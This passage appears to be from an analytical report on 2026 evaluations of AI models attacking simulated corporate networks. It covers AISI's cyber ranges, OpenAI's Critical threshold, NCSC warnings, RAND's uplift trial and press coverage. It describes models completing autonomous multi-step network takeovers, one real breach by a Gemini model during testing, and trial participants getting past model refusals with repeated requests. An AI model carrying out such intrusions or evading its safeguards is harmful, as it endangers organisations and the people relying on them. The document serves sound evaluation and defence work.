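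This calculation assumes that Sol had some chance of completing every necessary step. If there was a step it could never complete, greater reliability on the others would not have let it finish the attack.

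## What would count as a new capability, and has one appeared?

The Astra models' success on Zero Energy shows a new capability if GPT-5.6 Sol could never have completed some step of it. If Sol could do every step but failed too often, the Astra models are only more reliable. People often call such results a "step change", which can mean either of these things or two others.

### Four claims behind "step change"

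Some of the progress in 2026 looks like greater reliability. The newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 out of 10 runs, up from 3 for the older checkpoint, but it reached no new goals on that range.

Models may also have gained autonomy, completing more of a task without human direction. In AUTOPENBENCH, an agent solved 21% of the benchmark's tasks alone and 64% with human help. If a later agent solved 64% alone, it would achieve no more than the earlier agent did with help, but an attacker would no longer need the human helper and could run many agents at once.

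A model breaks from trend when it improves faster than the trend predicts, so the finding depends on which trend is used. AISI has estimated the doubling time for cyber time horizons at 8 months and at 4.7 months, which imply that horizons grow by a factor of about 2.8 or 5.9 a year. A model whose horizon was six times as long as a year earlier would be far above the 8-month trend but almost exactly on the 4.7-month trend. According to The Decoder, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above both.

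A new capability is harder to establish than any of these, because evaluators must show that older models could not have done the task with any reasonable number of attempts, budget or scaffold.

### New for AI models or new for human attackers?

A capability can be new for AI models even if people have long had it. For example, SpecterOps reused attack paths from its work for clients, so an AI model that follows one of them does something human professionals have already done.

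Zero Energy had no known path, so the route a model found there could be new in its details. But the Astra models worked the way human security researchers already do, by forming hypotheses, running experiments and building tools.

Finding an unknown weakness is also different from inventing a new kind of attack. According to Martin, Richard Horne, NCSC's chief executive, said in early November that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand weaknesses in the previous month. Someone had to find each one, but an attack on another weakness of a familiar type would not surprise an expert.

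A third comparison is with the typical attacker. If a criminal with little training can use an AI model to take over a company network, that criminal has gained an ability, even though experts had it long before.

### How to tell the claims apart

Evaluators can start by counting how often older models failed. If a model fails all ten of its runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 31%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 72 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% would take 368. At $85 a run, AISI's rough estimate for Claude Opus on The Last Ones, 72 runs would cost about $6,100. A well-funded attacker could easily afford that, though it is expensive for a routine test, so a "reasonable" number of attempts can be far more than ten.

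Testers can also give the older model more tokens, more attempts or a better scaffold. If it then succeeds, it already had the ability and the first test failed to bring it out. If it still fails, that is evidence of a real limit but not proof, because nobody can try every scaffold.

It also matters whether the new task requires something that earlier tasks did not, such as finding an attack route that the test's designers did not plant. A longer version of a familiar task is more likely to measure reliability. Even when it is a new kind of task, older models have to attempt it too, because otherwise the first success may show only that nobody had set the task before.

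Finally, evaluators can check whether the human's role changed. On AISI's ranges it did not change, because no model had human help during a run. The ranges therefore measure how far a model gets by itself, but not how much help an older model would have needed to get equally far.

The table applies the other tests to three results.

| | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
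| First success | Claude Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | Newer Mythos Preview checkpoint, 3 of 10 runs | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, all 23 finished runs |
| Failures by other models | 40 full-budget runs by six older models | Older Mythos Preview checkpoint and GPT-5.5, number of runs not given | GPT-5.6 Sol, number of runs not given |
| Might more resources help? | Probably, since scores were still rising at the cap | Unclear | AISI says they might |
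| What was new in the task | Length | An industrial stage after the ordinary IT stages | A route through a whole network that nobody planted |

### The Last Ones: probably no new capability

The older models failed in all 40 of their runs, but these were split among six models, with at most ten runs each, so they give limited evidence about any one model. If Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 had been equally good, there would still have been about an 11% chance that all three completions in their 20 runs were Mythos Preview's. When all 40 failures are included, that chance falls below 1%. Mythos Preview was therefore very probably better than the older models as a group, but the runs don't show that the best of them could never have finished.

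A later result suggests that Opus 4.6 could have finished a run. Kimi K3 got only slightly further on average, yet it finished one run in ten. This is only a hint, because two models that get about equally far may still fail at different steps. But AISI also found that models were still making progress when they reached the cap of 100 million tokens, so a higher cap might have been enough.

The first completions are good evidence of greater autonomy, because a model carried out a whole 32-step attack alone. Greater reliability could explain its success. The task was unusually long, but it followed a route through planted weaknesses that human attackers already knew how to exploit.

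### Cooling Tower: a barrier in an unexpected place

Cooling Tower looks more like a case where older models lacked a necessary capability. The older Mythos Preview checkpoint failed, and so did GPT-5.5, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. The blog attributes GPT-5.5's failure to unfamiliar industrial protocols, but AISI reported that Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. If GPT-5.5 stopped there too, its knowledge of industrial systems didn't affect the result.

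The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete the industrial part, but older models may have been able to complete it too if they had reached it. Evaluators could check this by starting an older model just past the point where it got stuck.

In the IT sections, the newer checkpoint may have learned to do a step that the older one never could, or it may have become better at a step that the older one could do occasionally. If the older checkpoint had ten runs, a difference of 3 to 0 would again arise by chance about 11% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence of a new capability at one step, and it isn't evidence of a new capability to attack industrial systems.

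### Zero Energy: the strongest candidate

According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, Zero Energy was meant to test whether models can manage without a planted route. Sol never succeeded on it and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every finished run, which is also a much larger change than on either earlier range.

The timing makes greater reliability a less convincing explanation. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at most about two months after Sol. On AISI's earlier trend, the failure rate would take roughly five to ten months to fall far enough. But Sol belongs to a cheaper line of models, so the gap between the two releases may not reflect how fast OpenAI's best models improved.

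Thesis9 reports that AISI had not seen models do original security research in its ranges before the Astra models did, but thought Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Both statements can be true, because the second is about what Sol might have done under other conditions, not what AISI observed.

Sol's runs on Zero Energy are a better comparison than runs on the earlier ranges, because Sol needed to experiment there just as the Astra models did. If its transcripts showed sensible experiments that came close to working, Sol would look like a less skilled version of Astra. If it never experimented, even when nothing else worked, the gap would look more like a new capability, unless a different prompt made Sol start experimenting.

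Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, so it could sometimes find a weakness nobody had planted. Zero Energy also required the agent to combine what it found into a route through a whole network.

Irregular's July assessment found that Sol had clear limitations against hardened targets and in coordinating an attack, and that it performed worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period. Sol may therefore have had many of the separate skills for Zero Energy without being able to combine them for long enough. This would be a missing capability if Sol could never have done so, and low reliability otherwise.

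Until someone gives Sol more resources, a new capability is a plausible explanation but not an established one. AISI's caveat doesn't mean that it expected Sol to succeed with those resources. The case for a new capability is stronger here than for the other two ranges because the task was of a new kind and the gap was so large.

### What does OpenAI's "Critical" threshold add?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines its levels by what a model can do, whatever earlier models could do. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria:

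- Without human intervention, it can find previously unknown weaknesses and develop working attacks on them, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems".
- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

Neither criterion sets a minimum success rate, so a model could cross the threshold by becoming more reliable at something its predecessor did very rarely. This is reasonable for a company choosing safeguards, because the danger depends on what the model can do, not on how it compares with the last one. But it also means that a Critical rating can't show that a capability is new.

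On 7 August, OpenAI said that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out Critical capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. It had given GPT-5.6 Sol the lower rating of High. When it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI made the stronger claim that the model met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating as meaning that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person "guiding each step". That wording allows occasional guidance, but the formal criterion excludes any human intervention.

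As part of its evidence, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the benchmark based on known weaknesses. The previous model had scored 78.5%, according to the blogger Goryachev, so Astra mostly improved on an existing ability.

The perfect score also overstates Astra's ability. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical commentary by noze, reports that the model scored 39.0% on a version of the test rebuilt with weaknesses from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. Astra may have learned about the older weaknesses from its training data, or the newer ones may be harder. Either way, its results on unfamiliar weaknesses are more relevant to the threshold.

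Goryachev also reports that Astra found two previously unknown weaknesses during OpenAI's tests. These finds are closer to the first criterion than any benchmark score, but two are not enough to show success in "many" critical systems. Irregular's assessment reported several more, but no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". OpenAI's threshold requires only "hardened" targets, so this doesn't directly contradict OpenAI, but the rating depends heavily on what "hardened" means.

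AISI's result mainly adds evidence for the second criterion, and Thesis9 reports that AISI pointed to that criterion in particular. The agents received only a high-level goal and had to attack a whole network, an ability that tests of single weaknesses can't measure. The evidence also comes from a government evaluator rather than the company selling the model.

How well the result fits the criterion depends on the terms "novel" and "end-to-end." The attack was novel in the sense that nobody had written a solution for the models to follow. But it may have consisted entirely of methods that experts know, and the criterion doesn't specify whether such an attack counts as novel. The result fits "end-to-end" less well because of the unintended head start.

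### The case that AI only speeds up old methods

People who investigate real attacks have seen little that is new. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) describes attacks in which criminals and others used AI agents. None of the weaknesses they exploited was "new or novel", and the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker could not already get. One of the report's writers was an incident handler, so the judgement draws on actual attacks. According to Martin, the agency added that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

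In the same post, the agency credited the attack software with "an uplift in capability". The software works faster than human attackers without it, searches exhaustively, learns from its failures immediately and costs little to run at scale. The agency was evidently using "capability" in two senses. The attackers' methods were not new, but the attackers could get much more done with them. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, similarly predicts that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but is unlikely to change their goals.

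Strong models have also used simple methods. Martin reports that when models from four leading companies reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

On this view, the ranges draw attention to the wrong thing. An agent that quickly tries every known method may look inventive to someone who sees only that it got in. For a company with an old, unrepaired weakness, it makes no difference whether the intruder could have invented a better method.

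This is a good argument about where most of the harm now comes from, but a weaker one about what the best models can do. An attacker who finds an easy way in has no reason to try a harder one, so attacks on poorly protected organisations can't show how a model would behave if the easy ways in were closed. Zero Energy closed many of them, but not all, and AISI saw the models start to experiment.

### Can a smaller model do the same?

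Another objection is that the newest models may not be needed for the headline results. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (May 2026) pointed to an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that he called "just as good", though it needed more scaffolding from the user.

If that holds generally, an ability reported as new in the latest model may be one that older or cheaper models already had. The large model would be easier to use, but someone willing to build the right scaffold could have achieved the same result earlier. Defenders who prepared only for attackers with access to the newest model would have prepared too late.

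Other studies give this argument some support. In Booz Allen's test, a low-ranked model matched the top model when it had better attack software. Happe and Cito's simple scaffold let a cheap model match Claude Opus 4.7 on a practice network.

A reader's comment under Schneier's post gives another reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was a great advance. The comment cites Daniel Stenberg, who created the widely used program curl, as reporting that the model found one new vulnerability in curl's code and raised three false alarms. Developers had already been checking that code with other AI models for months, so few easily found vulnerabilities may have been left. One well-examined program is also a poor guide to others, but the example shows that a large improvement on one test need not bring a large improvement elsewhere.

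The small-model comparison is about finding weaknesses, and a model that finds them well may still be unable to complete an attack on a network. The comparison also changes the human's role. If a person has to tell the smaller model where to look or what to try, that person is doing some of the work, and the larger model's advantage is autonomy. The objection is much stronger if the scaffold is a program that anyone can reuse without directing the model, because the smaller model and its scaffold are then as autonomous as the larger model.

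Happe and Cito's result is of that stronger kind, but it shows only that a cheap model can match an expensive one on an easy network. On a hard network, the more capable model may still have an advantage that no scaffold can offset.

### Different models and different settings

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the two sides are describing different models. The attacks that NCSC described in November relied largely on attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and without its cyber safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was already on public sale during the autumn, so resold access might have included it, but with cyber safeguards in place.

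The targets also differed. The real victims often had well-known weaknesses, whereas Zero Energy followed many good practices and had no planted attack route. It can therefore be true both that current attackers use old methods and that the best models can work out an attack for themselves on a better-protected network.

NCSC makes both claims. A week after its November post, it called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies, an IT news site. NCSC also said that comparable capability would probably reach open models during 2027. Real attackers could then have models as capable as the ones AISI tested, and could remove any safeguards.

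The remaining disagreement is over whether a weaker model could solve Zero Energy with a better scaffold and no human direction. If one did, the Astra models' advantage would be that they need less support. The case for a new capability would be much stronger if weaker models kept failing even with good scaffolds and large budgets.

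## What do range results say about real, defended networks?

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on one simulated network, Zero Energy. It might do worse or better against a real company, because Zero Energy is easier than a real target in some respects and harder in others.

### Which way does each difference push?

The table shows how each condition of the Zero Energy test probably affected the agents' success, compared with an attack on a real company.

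| Condition in the test | Likely effect on success | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No security team | Raises it | Nobody shuts the intruder out |
| No cost for being noticed | Raises it | The agent can act conspicuously |
| Start inside the network (assumed compromise) | Raises it | The agent skips the outer defences |
| Safeguards off | Raises it, compared with the public version | Neither refusals nor filters interrupt the attack |
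| Fewer machines | Could do either | There are fewer ways in, but also fewer places to search |
| No cloud systems or real users | Could do either | Both add ways in, and both add obstacles |
| No internet access | Lowers it | The agent can't look things up or download tools |
| No human guidance | Lowers it | A skilled person could redirect an agent that is stuck |

The lack of a security team probably matters most. On a real network, a slow attack gives defenders time to respond. Constantin reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took more than five. A team that shut every intruder out within five hours of the start would have stopped all 12 runs, while one that needed 16 hours would have stopped at most half. An attack that began on a Friday evening could be over by Saturday morning, when many companies have nobody on duty.

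These figures are based on the agent working at the same pace when it has to stay hidden. It would probably be slower, because it would have to avoid some of the quickest actions, and that would give the defenders more time.

Cheap attempts put defenders at a disadvantage because an attacker can afford to make many. Even if a team stopped 90% of attacks, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per attempt, ten would cost about $1,700. Real attempts on the same company are not independent, though, because the first may alert the defenders, who can then close the opening it used.

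Real users both help and hinder an attack. An attacker can trick them into giving access, which is impossible on a network without users, but they also notice when their computers behave strangely and report it.

For cloud systems, AISI has some evidence from a different kind of test. An AI model found the fault in AISI's research platform during a two-week exercise in which staff used several models to look for configuration errors. They worked on a staging version, a copy for trying out changes before they go live, and AISI says they found and fixed several real problems. So models can find faults in a real cloud system. But because these models were working for the system's owners, the exercise doesn't show whether an outsider could have found the same faults or used them without being caught.

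Many real networks are also less well protected than Zero Energy. NCSC now asks organisations to update internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)", according to KBY Technologies. But *AI Attacks on OT*, a post by the security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, discusses industrial control systems whose owners can't install updates even within three days. The Zero Energy result may be too optimistic for an organisation with many such systems and nobody watching them.

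### Can both official readings be right?

AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". NCSC warns that they are not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". The two statements concern different things, so they don't conflict, even though the first makes the results sound like an underestimate and the second an overestimate.

AISI's published results show the minimum that the models can do, and the models might do more with extra help. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks their abilities probably exceed those results.

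NCSC is describing how often the models would succeed across many organisations. If a model completes the same difficult range in 12 out of 12 attempts, it can certainly complete that range and may well be able to complete harder ones. It doesn't follow that the model could break into every well-secured network, especially one with active defenders.

The statistics support NCSC's caution. Even if Zero Energy had been chosen at random from all hardened networks, which it wasn't, one success there would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with the model being able to break into as few as 2.5% of them. Repeating the test on the same network a hundred times would not raise that figure.

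A lower success rate on a defended network would not contradict AISI either, because a model with the same abilities would be attempting a harder task.

### What does NCSC expect for British networks?

In the same post of 1 December, NCSC judged it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models are able to break into a proportion of British companies' networks. KBY Technologies reports that NCSC singled out networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard used mainly for essential services.

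NCSC's wording doesn't translate into a percentage, because "likely" conventionally means a probability of roughly 55% to 75% in British intelligence assessments, but "possible" has no fixed value. NCSC also didn't say how large the proportion might be, so the statement would be true whether the models could break into one network in a hundred or half of them. It also describes what the models could do, without forecasting that anyone will use them to do it.

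Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, also based the judgement on the level of security that the agency usually sees in companies, according to *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* (陈, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. This is a sensible way to use the range result, because a model that can get through a network built to good standards can probably get through some that fall short of them. The inference isn't certain, since a real network is larger and somebody may be watching it, but it assumes much less than the claim that AI can break into any hardened organisation.

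NCSC thinks that such attacks would probably be detectable. That helps only organisations that are able to respond in time.

KBY Technologies reports that the agency also expects that comparable capability will "likely" reach open-weight models during 2027, based on AISI's estimate of how far those models lag. Attackers could remove the safeguards from these models, so the version they can get would then be much closer to the version AISI tests.

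Another forecast is harder to check against range results. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. AISI's published evidence on industrial systems comes mainly from one range, Cooling Tower, which is too little to support or contradict the forecast. Whether such attacks happen also depends on who wants to attack infrastructure and how well its operators protect it. NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed.

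### Have real attacks increased?

In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, said that the most advanced AI could transform cyber attack and defence within months. Martin reported that software makers had released security fixes at record rates between that warning and 22 September, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

Two months later, NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but it dated the rise from September, so the two reports don't conflict. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some attacks took systems out of service and others gave the attackers access they could use later. Martin also mentions a break-in at the European Commission in October, reportedly carried out with one of the new attack programs.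 The FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using that program.

This fits an earlier assessment, covering the years to 2027, in which NCSC judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the ability to break into networks.

"Marked rise" doesn't tell us the size of the increase, though, and AI-assisted attacks could rise without any increase in total attacks if criminals who used to work by hand switched to AI. Victims and investigators may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. NCSC's judgement is worth taking seriously because it sees many incidents at first hand, but that judgement doesn't show how much extra harm AI has caused.

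The attacks were fast, cheap and mostly preventable, and they were also noisy, or easy to detect. Some attackers still caused outages or gained footholds, so the noise evidently didn't stop them, just as it doesn't stop agents on a range. A target without an effective security team is therefore less artificial than it seems. The NCSC warned that attacks may become quieter if the people who write future attack programs prioritize stealth.

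The record isn't enough to confirm the Zero Energy result, because most of these attackers seem to have used weaker models. A quiet attack by a stronger model might also be missing from the record because nobody has noticed it.

Models appear to have broken into real organisations with no criminal involved. The Record, the news site that published Martin's report, also reported in September that Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. Accidents like this show that an agent can sometimes enter a real network, but they don't give a success rate because nobody reports the failed attempts.

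### How much does AI help a human attacker?

The ranges measure what a model does alone. AISI also commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps people. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised controlled trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, half of whom could use AI tools. Their tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and included three complete attack chains. The participants were below expert level, and the researchers divided them into novices and people with a technical background.

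| Measured effect of AI access | Novices | Technical participants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completion of the easiest attack chain | 18 percentage points higher | 5 percentage points higher |
| Speed of those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The estimated effects of AI on completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the evidence as limited, including the evidence that novices gain more from AI.

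AI may have made a difference even though the result wasn't significant, because a trial of this size could detect only a very large effect within one skill group. If half of the participants were novices, all of them tried the easiest chain and about half succeeded, the margin of error on the 18-point gain would be about 22 points in either direction. The result would then be compatible with no effect or with a gain of 40 points.

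Another weakness of the speed comparison is that it covers only people who completed a challenge, and AI may have changed who finished. If AI helped some slower participants finish, the group with AI would include more slow people, and the comparison would understate how much time AI saved.

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of each chain. The researchers call this "onboarding", meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to carry on, but didn't help them equally at every stage. That fits the low completion rates on the harder chains.

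Safeguards also hindered some participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40% of that half, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-up requests. In this respect the trial was closer to ordinary public use than AISI's range tests are.

The trial is also old for this field. Its models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it ended about three months before AISI first reported a model finishing The Last Ones. It is a useful baseline for 2025 but provides very little information about attackers with access to GPT-6.2 Astra.

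### Why help and autonomous success can differ

RAND's figures and AISI's would measure different quantities even if they covered the same models. "Uplift", the help that AI gives a person, is the success rate of people with AI minus that of similar people without it, whereas a completion rate involves only the model.

The uplift a model provides depends on who uses it. Suppose a model completes an attack in 60% of its runs. A novice who succeeds 10% of the time alone could start the model and wait, which would raise their success rate by 50 percentage points. An expert who already succeeds 90% of the time might gain nothing.

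A model can also help a great deal without completing an attack alone. A model that always fails at step 20 of 32 has a completion rate of zero. But if it explains the first 19 steps well, a person who can do the rest might go from no chance of success to a good one.

Uplift can also be smaller than one would expect from a range score, because people may ask the wrong questions, ignore good advice or give up after a refusal. But the person's skill matters less as models become more autonomous. A novice who can obtain an unrestricted model and set it running should succeed about as often as the model does alone. The small gains in RAND's trial are therefore a poor reason to expect small gains from later models.

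### Which tests would narrow the gap?

As of 1 December, AISI planned to run separate tests with agents starting outside and inside the network, but had no results. These tests would show how much the agents gained from the misconfiguration in Zero Energy.

Some tests have included active defenders, but they don't show how an Astra model would fare against a competent human security team. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an older model against AI defenders, not people. Irregular's CyScenarioBench has monitoring tools in only some of its environments, and GPT-6 Astra's overall score combines results from both kinds.

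Stealth deserves separate attention because it matters most on a well-monitored network, and Astra hardly improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's evasion challenges. An evaluator could test stealth on a range by ending a run when the defenders identify the agent, then reporting the completion rate with and without that rule.

Defence is harder to score than attack. Dave Chismon, NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said in September that an attacker usually gets a clear sign of success, whereas defensive work "doesn't always have a clear success state". Defenders also work on live systems, so a mistake can cause the disruption they were trying to prevent. Martin reports that this is why Chismon thinks a person has to weigh each action, which limits how freely defenders can use AI. A fair test would therefore have to deduct points from a defender that disrupts the business.

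Newer models also need a new uplift trial. Aguirre and colleagues recommend making studies of people working with AI a standard part of cyber assessments. A trial that used the same model and network as an autonomous test could show how much a human attacker adds to what the model does alone.

Testing on more networks would also help. If a model broke into ten different hardened networks, with one attempt at each, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar networks would run from 69% to 100%. That result would be far more informative about real companies than ten more successes on Zero Energy. Building that many networks would be slow, because AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy alone.

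## How can these findings be reported accurately to the public?

Most people learn about these tests from a headline and perhaps the first few lines below it. Journalists covering AISI's April, May and December results mostly copied the scores correctly. Their mistakes were in how they described the scores and which test conditions they left out.

### April: a quotation and some defences

In April, AISI called Claude Mythos Preview "a step up over previous frontier models" and added that cyber performance had already been improving rapidly. The British trade publication Computing used a stronger word in its headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The headline puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word isn't in AISI's post or the rest of Computing's article. AISI may have used it elsewhere, such as in a statement to reporters,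 but readers can't tell whether it did.

"A step up" suggests that a model has gone somewhat further than others in the same direction, while "unprecedented" suggests a break with the past. "Unprecedented" is accurate for one result, since no model had finished The Last Ones before. But the headline applied the word to attack capability in general, and completing 3 of 10 runs on a weakly defended network doesn't support that.

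The article itself was better. It gave the 3 runs out of 10 and the average of 22 steps, and reported that the testers had told the model to attack and given it access to the network. It didn't mention that nobody was defending the network. It also quoted Muhammad Yahya Patel, an adviser at the security firm Huntress, as saying that AISI now thought offensive cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is more dangerous, but not necessarily twice as dangerous.

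AISI published its results for GPT-5.5 at the end of April. DigitalToday, a South Korean news site, reported that The Last Ones simulates real network environments "and defenses", but AISI had written earlier that month that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling. Readers relying on DigitalToday would conclude that GPT-5.5 had overcome a defended network in 2 of its 10 runs, a much stronger result than the real one.

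DigitalToday got the story from CoinPost, an outlet that covers blockchain, which got it from AISI. Details can change with each retelling, especially in translation. The error may have begun as a loose phrase, because The Last Ones is divided into subnets and a writer could call that a defence. AISI's posts are free to read, so checking the original would have taken a few minutes.

### May: "all" meant two

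The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview was the first model to finish both of AISI's published ranges. The Decoder reported in its headline that the model had cleared all of the institute's cyberattack simulations. This was true, but there were only two, and the model failed 11 of its 20 runs. Many readers would probably have assumed that there were more simulations and fewer failures. AISI itself wrote "both" and immediately gave the two success rates.

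Shah (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities". Only the Cooling Tower result gives this any support, and greater reliability could also explain that result. The headline's "advance rapidly" is safer because it doesn't specify the kind of progress. In everyday English, "new capabilities" can just mean improvement, so a journalist could easily make the stronger claim without intending to.

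### December: five hours and five months

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes. Constantin used the five-hour figure in the headline, as did Shanklin in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). "In five hours" makes that time sound typical, and "in as little as five hours" would have been accurate.

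Constantin and Zorz both gave the median time further down in their articles, and both cite AISI's technical report. KBY Technologies and Thesis9 gave the fastest time and the median cost but no median time, so a reader could easily combine the two and conclude that a typical attack takes five hours and costs $168. The median time may have been harder to find outside the technical report.

Some writers also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range. Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI*, correctly called the five hours the fastest run, but opened by saying that five months of work had turned into five hours of testing. Constantin put the same two figures in the headline and the line below it.

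As Thesis9 pointed out, this compares the time taken to build the test with the time taken to pass it. The builders had to set up every machine and try to close every way in, whereas an attacker needs only one way in that they missed. A human who solved the range in a week would also look astonishing by this comparison. A fairer comparison would use the time a human expert needs to solve the range. AISI has published an estimate of that time for The Last Ones, and a reporter could ask for a similar estimate for Zero Energy.

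Constantin also opened by writing that the model "broke into" a simulated, hardened company network. "Took control of" would have been more accurate, because the misconfiguration gave the agents a head start and the test did not measure the break-in as AISI had planned. Constantin explained the misconfiguration later in the article. Thesis9 also used "broke into", but it mentioned the head start in the same paragraph, so readers could correct the impression at once.

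AISI used the verbs "solve" and "compromise". Few people outside the field would know what it means to solve a network, and "compromise" is jargon. Journalists had to find another word, and the obvious one overstated the findings.

The EconoTimes headline described 12 runs of one test as "All 12 Tests", which suggests 12 different networks. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) is just as lively a headline, but it is accurate. It claims only that models solved the range the first time AISI used it.

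### When coverage understates the result

Some of the same headlines also made the December result look smaller than it was. Constantin, Shanklin, Antipov and EconoTimes named only GPT-6.2 Astra in their headlines, although GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, had also solved Zero Energy in every run that finished. Someone who read only those headlines would think this ability had arrived with a two-week-old model. AISI named both models in its title.

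In April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* covered both sides in its headline. The article then described the model as "less effective" at more complex attacks. That is correct about success rates, but a reader who stopped there would miss the main news, which is that AISI had found greater improvement on long attacks than on puzzles.

A blog post from the same week said that most coverage either oversold the result as an existential threat or undersold it as "just another benchmark". The criticism was fair, but the post's own title, *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*, leaves out that the network was simulated.

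Epoch AI's *Compiling all the public evidence on Mythos Preview’s cyber abilities* describes a more serious case for playing down the results. Some sceptics noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. The matching results are good evidence that Mythos Preview was not unique, but the lack of a catastrophe is much weaker evidence about what either model can do, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and attackers need time to adopt new tools.

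People also understate a result when they treat a limit of the test as a limit of the model. No security team was watching Zero Energy, so the test can't show whether the Astra models would get past one. A report can accurately say that AISI did not test this, without falsely reassuring readers that the models would fail.

Old articles can understate progress even if they were accurate when published. DigitalToday reported that no model had completed Cooling Tower, which was true when AISI published its GPT-5.5 results. About two weeks later, AISI announced that a model had done it.

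### The evaluators' own wording

Some of the strong language in the press came from Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, who wrote in a social media post that the models "blew through" the new tests. Constantin used the phrase in a version of the headline, and Shanklin put de Zoete's remark about expecting the range to hold "for a lot longer" directly under the headline. The post has no caveats, and "blew through" is an odd description of GPT-6 Astra, which took a median of 42.6 hours.

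AISI's technical report has plenty of caveats, as Zorz noted. But the two-sentence abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* warns only that the safeguards were off, and doesn't mention the head start or the lack of a security team. A third sentence could have covered both points, which matters because many journalists will read the abstract first and some will read nothing else.

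AISI's April post also makes a misleading comparison. AISI wrote that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks", and then described the multi-stage attacks that Mythos Preview could carry out. Computing quoted the whole passage. Part of the apparent change comes from comparing old results on short tasks with new results on long attacks. AISI could have made a fairer comparison, since it had also run GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on The Last Ones.

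The 1 December post by NCSC, the British cyber agency, has a title that is stronger than its text. The title is *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies, NCSC wrote of "a significant step up" in the text and warned against reading too much into the result. KBY Technologies used "step change" in its own headline, but included the warning in its article.

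NCSC has a good reason to write a forceful title, because its job is to persuade organisations to protect themselves and many will read only the title. The phrase is also defensible if it means only that progress was faster than expected, but readers will probably take it to mean a new capability, which the evidence doesn't establish. "AI models can take over a well-protected test network, so review your defences" would have been just as urgent and more exact.

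### What does "likely" mean?

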